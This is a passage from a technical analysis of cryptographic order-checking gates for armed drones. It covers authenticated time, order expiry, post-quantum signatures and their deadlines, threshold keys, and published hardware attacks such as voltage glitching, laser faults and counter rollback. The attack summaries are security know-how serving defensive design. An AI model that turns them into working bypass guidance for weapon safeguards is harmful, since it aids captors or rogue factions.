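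A two-way exchange solves this. The receiver sends a request when its own clock reads τ₁. The time server receives it at t₂, signs both times and replies at t₃, and the reply arrives when the receiver's clock reads τ₄. If θ is how far the receiver's clock is ahead, then

τ₁ − t₂ < θ < τ₄ − t₃.

An attacker who delays either message makes this range wider but cannot make it wrong. The attacker can still block the reply, which forces the receiver to shut down or carry on with a clock that may be wrong. Anderson and his co-authors add that the request reveals the receiver's clock reading, so an attacker could look for receivers with slow clocks and block only their replies.

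Attackers can also manipulate an OSNMA receiver's signals or its local reference time while still meeting the synchronisation requirement, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication*.

Authenticated signals can still help an order check in a limited way. Nobody outside the system has a Galileo key before its release, so a receiver that gets a valid key for 4 September can establish that the date is 4 September or later. The gate can then reject an order that expired on 3 September, even if its own clock shows an earlier date. An enemy can't produce keys early but can block later ones by jamming, so the keys set only an earliest possible time and cannot replace a working clock.

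Newer services aim to authenticate the signal's arrival time as well as its contents. Galileo's Signal Authentication Service began internal tests on 3 December 2025, and encryption is planned for nearly the whole constellation in 2026. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) explains that the service relies on files users download from the internet. A drone would therefore have to load these files before losing its link.

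The US counterpart, Chimera, is still experimental. AFRL's *Navigation Technology Satellite* describes a one-year programme of experiments on the NTS-3 satellite, including a test of Chimera, which authenticates orbit data and range measurements together. NTS-3 reached orbit in August 2025, and MeriTalk's *Space Force Launches Experimental Navigation Satellite* reports plans for around 100 experiments over the following year.

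None of this prevents jamming, and *Detecting GNSS misbehavior leveraging secure heterogeneous time sources* (2023) notes that cryptography cannot fully stop an attacker from replaying or relaying genuine signals. A gate whose clock has kept running hardly needs satellite time, because it can tolerate a few minutes of error.

### Expiry or revocation

The officials sometimes want to withdraw an order before it expires, because an enemy has captured the drone or a ceasefire has begun. They could sign a revocation, for example a message with a higher sequence number that permits nothing. But the drone has to receive the revocation, and an enemy can block it by jamming the signal or putting a captured drone in a metal box.

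Requiring three officials to approve a revocation prevents someone who steals a single official's device from disarming the fleet. However, getting all three approvals may take so long that the revocation comes too late.

An order can expire without the drone receiving any message, but the owner must keep renewing orders, and jamming can block renewals just as it can for Zittrain's expiring weapons. Suppose every order lasts L hours and headquarters sends a replacement every R hours. When contact stops, the drone's current order has between L − R and L hours left. With six-hour orders renewed every hour, that is five to six hours, whether the enemy is jamming the drone in battle or has captured it. Raising L to 72 hours lets the drone keep fighting through almost three days of jamming, but it also gives a captor almost three days to use the drone within the limits of the order.

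Campbell proposes reducing a platform's authority in steps. For the first 24 hours without contact, the platform may do everything its orders permit. It then may no longer recommend engagements. After 48 hours it may only sense passively and report its status, and after 72 hours it may only protect itself and send a locating signal. This suits a reconnaissance drone, which stays partly useful. A weapon would still lose its main function on the second day, so an enemy would need to jam it for only 24 hours to make it mostly ineffective.

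How serious a problem this is depends on the length of the mission. A quadcopter that flies for 40 minutes can receive a two-hour order on the ground and needs no contact afterwards. The underwater vehicle is harder to handle, because if a ceasefire begins in July, nobody can withdraw its September order while it is out of contact. The designers could make it surface and obtain a fresh signature before arming, but then anyone who jams that exchange can keep it disarmed.

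Expiry is a better defence than revocation against a domestic faction. A faction that seizes the transmitters can block a revocation, but it can't make the officials sign renewals. It would still control every armed unit until the current orders ran out, so 72-hour orders could give it three days, perhaps enough to complete a coup.

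## Post-quantum signatures on small, long-lived weapons

An expiry time limits how long one order stays valid, but the verification key may remain in a weapon for thirty years. The signatures resist forgery only if nobody can compute the private key x from the verification key Y = x·G. Today's computers can't do this, but a large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm, which solves the discrete logarithm problem efficiently.

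Nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break today's signatures, and the NSA says in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) that expert assessments differ widely. The agency sets requirements now because military systems often stay in use for decades. It also says that longer RSA or elliptic-curve keys won't solve the problem.

In the fleet of 10,000 drones, an enemy with a capable quantum computer could read the public key Y from a single wreck, compute the private key x, and write valid orders for every drone. The rule that three of five officials must sign would no longer help, because the enemy would have the whole private key without needing any shares. The public-key design would be as weak as the design with one shared secret. A separate secret key for each drone would still protect the fleet, since quantum computers are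 much less effective against symmetric cryptography with long keys.

### Forging later and decrypting later

An enemy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a capable quantum computer exists, and better encryption adopted later will not protect messages already recorded. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives this risk as a reason for acting.

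Signatures are different because a forged order is useful only if some weapon still accepts the old key. If the owner replaces every vulnerable key before a quantum computer can break it, the forged orders will be rejected. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the US deadlines for important civilian systems are the end of 2030 for key establishment, the step that sets up encryption, and a year later, the end of 2031, for signatures.

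That extra time is of little use if nobody can change the key. If a designer fixes an elliptic-curve key in a chip in 2026, the weapon will still rely on that key in 2050. Similarly, the NSA treats signatures on firmware, the low-level software in a device, as more urgent than other signatures because the algorithm that checks them is often fixed for the life of the system.

The design in which a BLS signature decrypts a missing value V has the same weakness as recorded messages. An enemy can copy the encrypted value from a wreck and could later use a quantum computer to compute the officials' secret s from the public key P = s·G₁. That secret would unlock V in every copy the enemy had kept, even if the rest of the fleet had changed keys.

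Old signatures would also become weaker evidence. Once anyone with a quantum computer can forge signatures under the officials' old key, an archived order no longer proves that they signed it, unless a trustworthy record shows that the signature existed before then.

### Larger signatures on slow links

Post-quantum signatures run on ordinary computers, but their security depends on problems that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. ML-DSA and FN-DSA use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS use only hash functions.

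The main drawback of post-quantum signatures for a weapon on a slow radio link is their size. At 9,600 bits a second, a signature of B bytes takes 8B/9,600 seconds to send, not counting overhead or retransmission.

| Scheme | Signature (bytes) | Time at 9,600 bits a second | Status under the NSA's current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (elliptic curve) | 64 | 0.05 s | Not approved |
| FN-DSA, smaller version | 666 | 0.6 s | Not approved, and the NSA does not expect to add it |
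| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 2.0 s | Not approved |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 3.9 s | Approved for all signing |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 | 6.5 s | Not approved |
| LMS and XMSS | Depends on settings | Depends on settings | Approved for software and firmware only |

Campbell lists ML-DSA-87 at 4,595 bytes, which would save only about 0.03 seconds.

A four-second delay hardly matters for a drone that receives its order on the ground, but the delays add up when many drones need separate orders. Sending 9,950 signatures over one such channel takes about nine minutes with Ed25519 and almost eleven hours with ML-DSA-87. Signing one order for a group of drones would avoid most of that time. For the underwater vehicle, an acoustic link at 100 bits a second would need about five seconds to send an Ed25519 signature and more than six minutes to send an ML-DSA-87 signature.

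Lost packets make the difference larger. If the radio sends 200 bytes per packet and loses 5 per cent of packets at random, a 64-byte signature arrives at the first attempt 95 per cent of the time. An ML-DSA-87 signature needs 24 packets, which all arrive at the first attempt about 29 per cent of the time. The receiver can request the missing packets if it has a return link. Otherwise, the sender has to repeat packets or add error-correcting data.

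The computation is probably a smaller burden. Campbell estimates that the combined security checks in his design take about 15 milliseconds, give or take 40 per cent, on a Cortex-A53 class processor. He derived the cryptographic part from published benchmarks and projected the rest from comparable workloads. A Cortex-A53 is powerful enough to run a full operating system, so the estimate is a poor guide to performance on a secure element with a few kilobytes of working memory. On such a chip, memory could be a tighter limit than computation, because the gate has to handle a signature of several kilobytes as well as the order.

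FN-DSA looks attractive because its signatures are small, and Campbell chooses it for maritime satellite links. He warns that signing needs high-precision floating-point arithmetic and can leak secrets through timing or power use, especially on small processors. This matters in his design because the platforms sign their own reports. In an order check, only the officials' devices sign and the weapon holds no secret to leak, so his objection applies mainly at headquarters. The NSA still prefers ML-DSA because implementation errors that affect security seem more likely with FN-DSA.

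### US requirements and dates

The NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) lists the algorithms approved for "national security systems". *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) includes weapon systems in this category. Unless the NSA notes otherwise, new acquisitions must comply from 1 January 2027. By 31 December 2030, owners must phase out equipment that cannot support the new algorithms. Use of the algorithms becomes mandatory by 31 December 2031.

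The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) applies the 2030 and 2031 dates to all the department's systems unless otherwise noted. It warns that an enemy with a quantum computer could forge signatures on firmware updates and infect weapons with malware that might go undetected. According to MeriTalk, the department released the strategy on 23 June 2026.

Some timetables set a later deadline for small devices. A commentator's guide, *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, puts the deadline for "niche" and constrained equipment at 2033, as does Campbell. Stern gives 2031 as the default and says particular product lines may get their own schedules. A contractor designing a gate can't safely assume the gate will qualify for the later date.

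Under these rules, the commercial algorithm for signing orders would be ML-DSA-87. LMS and XMSS are permitted for signing the gate's firmware but not the orders. FROST and BLS signatures do not qualify because they depend on elliptic curves. The most sensitive equipment follows separate NSA guidance, so a gate certified at that level might use a different algorithm.

The rules also restrict the quantum-resistant alternative, which is to give each drone its own secret key. In November 2025 the Department of War's *Preparing for Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* barred the department's components from buying or testing commercial products that rely on pre-shared keys for quantum resistance, except for keys that NSA infrastructure supplies to high-grade devices. The memorandum also requires approval before anyone in the department tests a post-quantum product, so a prototype gate would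 need approval too.

### Sharing a post-quantum key among officials

The NSA lists threshold signatures among the technologies for which it has no generally approved solution, and tells system owners to consult it before using them. Identity-based encryption, which the design with the missing value V needs, is on the same list. NIST has not yet finished a threshold standard.

ML-DSA is harder to split among several signers than a Schnorr signature. Its main equation is similar, z = y + c·s, where s is the secret and y is a random mask. But s and y consist of small numbers, and the signer must discard the attempt and start again if any number in z is too large, because publishing it would leak information about s. Officials who sign jointly must run this test without exposing the pieces of a failed attempt. Combining ordinary secret shares also usually means multiplying them by large weights,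 so the results are no longer small enough for the scheme.

If a threshold protocol produces a standard ML-DSA-87 signature, the weapon can check it with an ordinary, approved verifier. The unapproved threshold protocol then stays at headquarters, where the owner can replace it without modifying the weapon.

A simpler option avoids threshold cryptography. The gate stores five ordinary ML-DSA keys, one for each official, and requires valid signatures from three of them. It must check that the three keys are different, or one official could submit all three signatures. The signatures total 13,881 bytes and take about 11.6 seconds to send at 9,600 bits a second. The designer can use approved algorithms throughout, and investigators can see whose keys approved the order. But the gate has to receive a new key whenever an official leaves.

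Hash-based signatures such as LMS are awkward to share for another reason. An LMS key is a large set of one-time keys arranged in a tree, whose root value is the public key. Each signature uses up one of the one-time keys. If the signers use the same one for two orders, an attacker may be able to combine the signatures and forge a third order. The signers therefore have to keep a reliable record, called the state, of which keys they have used.

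Suppose three officials in one bunker use key 18 while another group, out of contact, also believes that 18 is next. With a three-of-five rule, any two groups share at least one official, whose device could refuse to use key 18 again. But a device restored from an old backup would have no record of the first use. With a two-of-five rule, the groups might share no members. The owner could reserve a separate range of keys for each of the ten possible groups of three, but this would waste many keys.

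The NSA recommends keeping the state in hardware and preventing its reuse when someone backs up or transfers keys. It considers ML-DSA a reasonable choice for distributed signing. It prohibits HSS and XMSSMT, related schemes in which one tree signs the roots of others, although these could give each signing device its own tree.

None of this affects the weapon much, because a device that only verifies LMS signatures has no one-time keys to track. The NSA also expects a commercial product of this kind to pass only the tests that the algorithm is implemented correctly, not the fuller validation required of signing hardware.

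### FROST and BLS in a simulated swarm

The most direct benchmarks of threshold signatures for drones come from Edinburgh Napier University and cover the older schemes, which are vulnerable to quantum attack. *Securely Scaling Autonomy* (Rochford, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports tests of three FROST libraries (Kryptology, Zcash and Bank of Italy) and two BLS libraries (BLSTRS and BLSTTC).

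They ran every test on one Intel i5-12450H computer, with 12 logical processors and 7.6 gigabytes of memory available. Groups ranged from 5 to 100 members, and either 33 or 66 per cent of them had to sign. The first tests measured only computation. For later tests with up to 40 members, they added artificial delays averaging 50 or 120 milliseconds and random packet losses of 2 or 5 per cent.

Creating the shared key was by far the slowest step. When the group grew from 5 members to 100, a full cycle of key creation, signing and verification took about 3,000 to 5,000 times longer, depending on the library. With 100 members, the Zcash library needed 24.4 seconds to create the key but only 29 milliseconds to sign. The Bank of Italy library was the fastest over the full cycle but took 291 milliseconds to sign. How well a library was programmed often mattered more than which curve it used. Rochford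 and colleagues considered Zcash the best all-round choice for signing in large volumes.

Five officials would hardly notice these delays, because they create a key only once and reading the order takes them far longer than the computation. If the Zcash library slowed down by a factor of 3,000 to 5,000, its full cycle for five members took roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds before the slowdown.

The setup leaves out most of the problems a real drone would face. The computer wasn't running flight software that competed for its processor, and it didn't depend on a small battery. Random packet loss is also milder than jamming, which can cut off half the group for minutes at a time.

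In this study the drones hold the key shares and vote on the swarm's decisions, whereas under an order check they only verify signatures. An enemy that captures 33 drones from a swarm of 100 with a 33 per cent threshold could therefore sign for the whole swarm if it can extract their key shares.

The Rochford team acknowledge that quantum computers threaten both schemes, but suggest that quantum-resistant key exchange and encryption probably deserve priority over an approved signature algorithm for now. That is reasonable for a swarm whose operators can update its software, but poor advice for a gate with a permanent key. The Department of War also says that a solution won't count as fully post-quantum if it protects only confidentiality and lacks post-quantum authentication.

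### Requiring two kinds of signature

A designer who doubts the newer mathematics can make the gate require two signatures on every order, for example Ed25519 and ML-DSA-87, so that a forger has to break both. If the gate accepted either one alone, the forger would only have to break the weaker. The extra signature adds only 0.05 seconds of radio time.

The NSA does not require such hybrids and generally discourages them. It argues that security products fail more often because of faulty implementation or configuration than because of broken algorithms, and that a second algorithm adds code that can contain mistakes. This is a serious concern for a gate, where a bug in the code that reads orders could let an enemy take control by radio.

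However, the NSA is mainly considering systems that someone can update. If someone breaks ML-DSA in 2040, a web server's owner can install another algorithm, but a sealed gate's owner may have to scrap the gate. Pairing ML-DSA with Ed25519 would help only until a quantum computer arrived. A hash-based signature would be a better partner in a thirty-year weapon, because a break in lattice mathematics would not affect it. SLH-DSA is a hash-based signature that doesn't require the signer to keep state, but it adds at least 6.5 seconds of transmission time at 9,600 bits a second and lacks NSA approval.

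### Replacing a key that was meant to be permanent

The designer fixes the verification key in hardware so that a captor or faction cannot install another. The same protection stops the rightful owner from changing the key after a theft, a mathematical discovery or the arrival of a quantum computer.

When personnel change, the officials in a threshold scheme can create new shares of the same private key x, so the verification key Y stays the same. Old shares do not combine with new ones. But three former officials who kept their old shares could still sign together, so the procedure works only if enough former officials delete theirs.

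The gate can hold two levels of key so that Y itself can be replaced. It would use a permanent root key only to check messages that install a new order key, and the current order key to check orders. The officials would use the root perhaps a few dozen times in the weapon's life, so a hash-based scheme such as LMS would suit it, because they could manage to track that many one-time keys. The NSA already prefers LMS or XMSS for long-lived firmware roots. An owner could deliver the new order key inside a signed firmware update.

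Whoever controls the root can install a new order key and then command the weapon. The root therefore needs at least as many independent signers as an order does, preferably from outside the military units that hold the weapons. If a single technician at a contractor can sign an update, the three-of-five rule on orders protects very little. The gate must also reject old updates, or an enemy could reinstall a key the owner has withdrawn.

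The root must resist quantum computers from the start. Otherwise an enemy with a quantum computer could forge an update and install its own key, even in a weapon whose order check uses ML-DSA-87. Stern reports that the NSA's revised product requirements will all include quantum-resistant updates at a minimum.

Alternatively, the factory can install several order keys, perhaps based on different mathematics, and let the owner permanently disable them one at a time. No one can add a key later, which removes the risk of a malicious update, but the owner can run out of keys. The gate should accept a command to disable a key only if that same key signed it, so that an enemy who can forge one key's signature can't disable the others.

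The last option is to replace the gate by hand. The Department of War distinguishes three options for existing systems: replacing the cryptography in place, changing or adding hardware, and retiring the system. It expects cryptographic hardware generally to need the second. Replacing the gates on 10,000 drones means opening each one, and a depot that can fit new gates has the parts and tools a domestic faction would want.

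Updates also miss weapons that are out of reach. Stern notes that if 99 per cent of a network's devices have new encryption, about 98 per cent of communications are secure, but a forger can use any remaining old identity to impersonate other devices. A fleet that only receives orders is less vulnerable, because an order forged with the old key works only on drones that still accept that key. If the owner updates 9,900 of the 10,000 drones, a forger can command the other 100.

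Captured drones will be among those that never receive the update. An enemy could store them until a quantum computer is available, but it would have little reason to wait, because it can immediately attack the chip that runs the check.

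## Laboratory attacks on secure chips

An attacker with a chip on a laboratory bench can often learn its secrets without opening it. In side-channel measurement, the attacker records the chip's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions while it computes, and infers a secret from the pattern. In fault injection, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip with a voltage dip, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light to cause an exploitable error. In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the package and reads or alters the circuit itself. In interception, the attacker taps the wires between the chip and an external memory.

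Many published attacks try to extract a secret key, but a gate that holds only a verification key has none. Someone who captures the gate gains more by making it skip the signature test. The gate's program contains an instruction equivalent to "if Verify(Y, m, σ) is not 1, refuse", and one well-timed fault may be enough to get past it.

### Attacks that extract keys

In February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, showed how he had broken an Infineon Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a type of security chip, with an invasive attack. *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (Tarnovsky, 2010) describes stripping such chips, imaging their layers and tracing the wires that carry data from memory. *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010) cites an estimate that up to 100 million computers contained chips of this type.

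Accounts differ on how long the attack took. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, gives about nine months, while IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Security Codes* and LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* give six. The LinuxSecurity article puts the price of the electron microscope at around $70,000. According to a press report quoted in BiggerIsBetter's *Hardware TPM Hacked*, Infineon replied that it had known such attacks were possible, but that independent tests had found they needed too much skill to affect many users. That answer is reasonable for laptops, but a state that captures weapons can hire people with the skill.

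The EUCLEAK attack of 2024 needed much less equipment, which cost roughly $11,000. Thomas Roche and others at the security laboratory NinjaLab found a leak in Infineon's cryptographic library, which runs on the secure element in YubiKey 5 login tokens and many other devices. The leak let them extract a token's secret ECDSA key and so clone the token (Kondziela 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*). The attack took a few minutes of measurement on an opened token.

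An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. If u is the hash of the message, x the private key and k the fresh random number for that signature, then s·k = u + r·x. To compute s, the chip divides by k, and the time Infineon's library took to do this depended on k. An attacker who works out k from the emissions can compute x = (s·k − u)/r.

A gate that only verifies signatures never handles the nonce k or the private key x, so EUCLEAK would reveal nothing useful. The officials' signing devices are more exposed because they handle both. Someone who borrowed a device with a similar leak for an afternoon and then returned it might copy that official's key without anyone noticing.

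TEE.fail is an interception attack on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that should keep data secret even from whoever runs the computer. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) tapped the memory of current Intel and AMD servers with second-hand equipment costing under $1,000, whereas earlier work had cited about $170,000. Battering RAM, a related attack published a few weeks earlier, used a circuit board costing about $50 on the older DDR4 memory. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) says TEE.fail takes three minutes, though the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel.

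These servers encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognise repeated values. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to authenticate attestations, the signed statements of what a processor is running, from one fully updated Intel machine and could then sign false ones. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no fix, because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks.

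This matters if headquarters relies on a weapon's attestations, as in the hardware guarantees that Aarne and Petrie propose. A captor with the attestation key could bypass the gate and still report that the gate was intact. Some cloud users have responded to TEE.fail by accepting only processors in known, secure buildings, but a weapon in the field can't be protected this way.

### Attacks that skip the test

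The closest public analogue to the gate is the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller that Raspberry Pi released in August 2024. It supports secure boot, though it isn't a certified secure element. Secure boot checks the digital signature on the chip's program at start-up and blocks the program if it is unsigned. The chip needs only a fingerprint of a public key to do this.

Raspberry Pi hid a 128-bit secret in the permanent memory of one of its chips, locked the chip and offered $10,000 to the first person who could read the secret within a month. When nobody did, the company doubled the prize, extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and received four valid entries, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*. Hextree, a firm it had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack, and all five required physical access.

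Although the goal was to read a secret, two of the winners did so by defeating the signature check:

- Marius Muench used a brief voltage dip to make the chip skip one instruction and start a program without checking its signature. He described several months of work with many dead ends.
- Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and aimed a custom-built, low-budget laser at the back of the chip. The chip then checked the signature of a genuine program but ran a different one.

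Aedan Cullen attacked the chip's settings instead. When he interrupted the power to its permanent memory, the chip misread its configuration and started with debugging enabled. A debugger can read and change a running program's data, so in a gate it could probably change the result of the signature test.

Hextree used two electromagnetic pulses to make part of the permanent memory readable and writable. This would be especially dangerous in a gate with room for additional verification keys, because a captor might be able to install one.

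The security company IOActive used a focused ion beam to read stored bits directly, though so far only as the combined value of two neighbouring cells. The technique threatens secret keys but not a public verification key.

*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) reports that later revisions of the chip fixed all four fault attacks, but lists no fix for the ion-beam method. Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (September 2026) describes a new laser attack by Donjon, the security team of the wallet maker Ledger. The team shone infrared light through the back of an opened chip, switched the disabled debugger back on and read the secret.

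Hobbyists can repeat such an attack once experts have found it, as happened with the Xbox 360. In 2011, hackers found that a tiny, precisely timed signal on the processor's reset pin made it execute an instruction wrongly, which let them run any program without breaking the console's cryptography. They turned the method into a small circuit board that owners solder in. Tom's Hardware's *Modder finishes nine-year Xbox 360 voltage glitch mod with a $4 microcontroller* (2026) describes a hobbyist who gave up in 2017 and succeeded in 2026, using a $4 board to copy the console's memory and load ready-made, downloadable timing files onto the glitching board.

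### Turning back a counter

Attackers can also target the monotonic counter that a gate uses to reject replayed orders. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin attacked such counters in ordinary PCs. TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* explains that many PCs run their TPM as software inside the main processor and store its record of failed PIN attempts on a separate flash chip. The record is encrypted, but an attacker can save a copy and restore it after each batch of guesses.

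Newer flash chips include a protected counter that is supposed to prevent this. On chips from the manufacturer Winbond, a suitable voltage glitch took about a second to expose the key that authenticates the counter. AMD's processors sent the command to advance the counter but never checked that it had advanced, so a circuit board between the processor and the flash chip could discard the command and report success. In the worst case, guessing a six-digit PIN took about 20 days instead of 19 years.

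According to iXBT's *Откат чипа флеш-памяти сдвинул худший перебор 6-значного PIN BitLocker с 19 лет* (2026), researchers found a BitLocker PIN in 57 minutes on one laptop and in under seven minutes on another. AMD planned patches between November 2026 and February 2027, while Winbond gave no date.

A gate that stores its sequence number on a separate flash chip could have the same weakness. The number should be stored inside the chip that runs the order check, and the gate should read the new number back before it permits the action.

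| Attack | What the attackers obtained | Reported equipment and effort | Use against a gate with only a verification key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnovsky, Infineon chip | Protected data | Electron microscope, about $70,000; six to nine months | None from the data alone |
| EUCLEAK | Private signing key | About $11,000; minutes of measurement | None |
| TEE.fail | Attestation key | Under $1,000; three minutes | False reports that the gate is intact |
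| IOActive, RP2350 | Stored bits, in pairs | Focused ion beam | None |
| Muench, RP2350 | Unsigned program runs | Voltage glitching; several months | Skips the test |
| Courdesses, RP2350 | Unsigned program runs | Low-budget custom laser | Skips the test |
| Cullen, RP2350 | Debugging restored, then the secret | Control of one power pin | Could change the result |
| Hextree, RP2350 | Locked memory opened | Electromagnetic pulses | Could add a key |
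| Ledger Donjon, RP2350 | Debugging restored, then the secret | Infrared laser | Could change the result |
| Xbox 360 | Unsigned program runs | Small circuit board and a $4 programmer | Skips the test |
| TU Berlin, PC counters | Counter restored; in one case its key | Custom circuit board; about a second for the key | Allows replay |

### What a security rating measures

Under Common Criteria, an international evaluation standard, an accredited laboratory tests a product against the claims in its security target document. For smartcards and similar chips, the evaluators score each successful attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of samples and equipment it needs, giving harder attacks more points. A chip passes the most demanding vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.5, if the evaluators find no practical attack that scores below 31.

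The evaluators score how hard an attack is to discover and how hard it is to repeat, then add the two scores. Discovery corresponds roughly to F, the effort of working out a method, and repetition to h, the work on each drone. The total can obscure h, which matters most. A chip that is very hard to break once and easy to break again may score the same as one that takes moderate work every time, but only the second would slow a faction with 5,000 drones to convert. The faction may also have the drawings and a depot full of samples, so the score would overstate the difficulty of an attack that earned points for needing them.

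Ratings can also overstate a gate's protection because people often read them as a measure of how well a chip keeps secrets. Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Tamper resistance and hardware security* (2010) gave smartcards an attack time of weeks to months, and low-cost protected microcontrollers days to weeks. Such figures are of little use in judging a gate unless they cover skipping a test as well as reading a key. On the RP2350, reading the memory directly required an ion beam, while a voltage dip was enough to get past the signature check.

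Smartcard evaluators test chips against fault attacks, so a good certificate is relevant evidence, but it covers only the claims in the security target. If the security target doesn't mention the signal that permits arming, the certificate doesn't cover that signal. A certificate for the chip also doesn't cover the order-check program that a contractor later writes for it, or the wire from the chip to the fuze.

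Evaluators can also miss flaws. NinjaLab says that the EUCLEAK flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. A certificate means only that a competent laboratory, with limited time and the methods of its day, found no attack easy enough to fail the product.

FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, sets requirements at four levels rather than scoring attacks. Every module must protect public keys from substitution, which a gate needs. Level 2 requires evidence of tampering, such as seals. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure, and the module must erase its secrets if someone opens a cover. Only Level 4 explicitly requires protection against fault injection, so a Level 3 certificate is weak evidence that a gate would withstand the faults that broke the RP2350.

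A gate might not even need that certificate, because the NSA doesn't expect full validation of a commercial product that only verifies LMS signatures. That makes sense if the purpose is to protect secrets, but for a weapon, skipping validation would leave out the physical tests that matter most.

### Countermeasures against faults

A designer can make the gate run the signature test twice and compare the results. The program can represent "yes" as a long pattern of bits that a random error is unlikely to produce, and can count its steps to detect whether any were skipped. Random delays make it harder for an attacker to time a fault, and sensors can reset the chip if they detect one.

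The RP2350 had most of these protections, so the challenge also tested them. The code that receives the reboot command was hardened against faults, but Muench successfully attacked a later function that relied on its inputs already being safe. Hextree found that an attacker can observe the random delays through side channels.

The sensors also missed faults. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* notes that the chip has only four sensors, so a laser can disturb a spot that none of them covers. Electromagnetic pulses can be similarly localized. Muench and colleagues found that the sensors were calibrated for the chip's normal 150 MHz clock, but the start-up program they attacked runs on a slower one. Even with the sensors at their highest sensitivity, Hextree got enough voltage glitches past them to make attacks feasible.

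Adding a second test should make an attack much slower. If a fault succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the attacker can make ten attempts a second, skipping one test takes 100 seconds on average. If the attacker must skip two tests in the same run and the faults are independent, the chance of success falls to one in a million and the average time rises to about 28 hours. These figures are invented, and assuming independence is optimistic because an attacker who has learned to time one fault can often time another. After the challenge, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how hard it is to inject several faults, how much a laser attack costs and how well its sensors work. The DS28C36, a secure memory chip in one hardware wallet, resisted single laser faults in tests, but researchers extracted its protected data with two well-timed pulses.

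The best result for the defence is in protecting secrets. In July 2025, Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on its hardened software for AES, a standard encryption method. The software splits each sensitive value into random parts and shuffles the order of its operations. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had won after almost six months. The company then switched off the shuffling to make the task easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. Its own analysts could distinguish a key of all zeros from one of all ones, but couldn't significantly narrow the search for an ordinary key. The prize may be too small to attract the best attackers, and software that resists side-channel measurement can still be vulnerable to faults that an attacker induces.

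Fault injection can make a chip skip the instruction that checks an order. Leaving a value V that the device needs out of its memory, and supplying it in the signed order, protects against this better than repeating the check a third or fourth time, because skipping an instruction doesn't produce V. This assumes the captor can't find a substitute for V.

### From the bench to a captured weapon

The RP2350's attackers had advantages that an enemy might lack. They could buy as many chips as they wanted, read detailed documentation and practise on chips whose contents they already knew. A captured gate might use a chip that is not on public sale, encased in hard resin and protected by circuits that erase its keys when someone opens the case. These obstacles could make the first break much slower.

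Researchers rarely get to test military chips in public, so outsiders can't measure how much these chips slow an attacker. The lack of published attacks on a military chip is poor evidence of its strength, since the people who have samples generally don't publish. If the chip that checks signed orders is a commercial secure element, as it probably would be in a cheap drone, the enemy can buy the same part, practise on thousands of copies, and use captured drones only for the final step.

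The number of drones matters most when failed attempts can ruin a drone. Suppose the gate locks itself permanently after ten faults, and each fault again has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The enemy would have about a 1 per cent chance with one drone, but a 39 per cent chance of opening at least one of 50. A faction with 5,000 drones could expect to open about 50 and ruin the rest. The lock has to count faults that the sensors detect, because if it counted invalid signatures, an enemy could disable a drone by radio with ten forged orders. But faults that the sensors miss then don't count towards the limit, so an attacker who avoids detection can keep trying indefinitely.

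## Counterfeit chips and hardware trojans

The laboratory attacks all began with a chip that worked as its maker intended, but a gate can also be unsound before the army receives it. A counterfeit part is one whose seller misrepresents what it is or where it came from, such as an old chip salvaged from scrap and sold as new. Counterfeiters want money and usually have no interest in the weapon, so their chips tend to fail at unpredictable times. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to the circuit itself, made to do what the person who inserted it wants.

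If a counterfeit chip in a gate stops working, no order gets through and the warhead stays unarmed, which hurts the owner but doesn't help a thief. A counterfeit that keeps working can be more dangerous, because it may lack protections the designer relied on. For instance, Raspberry Pi fixed four fault attacks on the RP2350 in later revisions of the chip. A dealer who relabelled early stock as a later revision would be selling chips that are still vulnerable to the published attacks.

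A trojan could do much more damage. If every gate in the fleet of 10,000 drones secretly accepts a second verification key, whoever holds the matching private key can command all of them by radio. The fleet is then as exposed as one with a single shared secret, except that the attacker doesn't have to capture a drone first.

### Counterfeits in military supply chains

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) spent a year investigating counterfeit electronics in American weapons and found about 1,800 cases, involving more than a million suspect parts from over 650 suppliers. According to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), the inquiry covered transactions in 2009 and 2010. Committee staff traced well over 100 of the cases through the resellers, and more than 70 per cent of the suspect parts in those cases came from China. One batch, meant for filters on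 a Navy helicopter, changed hands five times before a subcontractor bought it.

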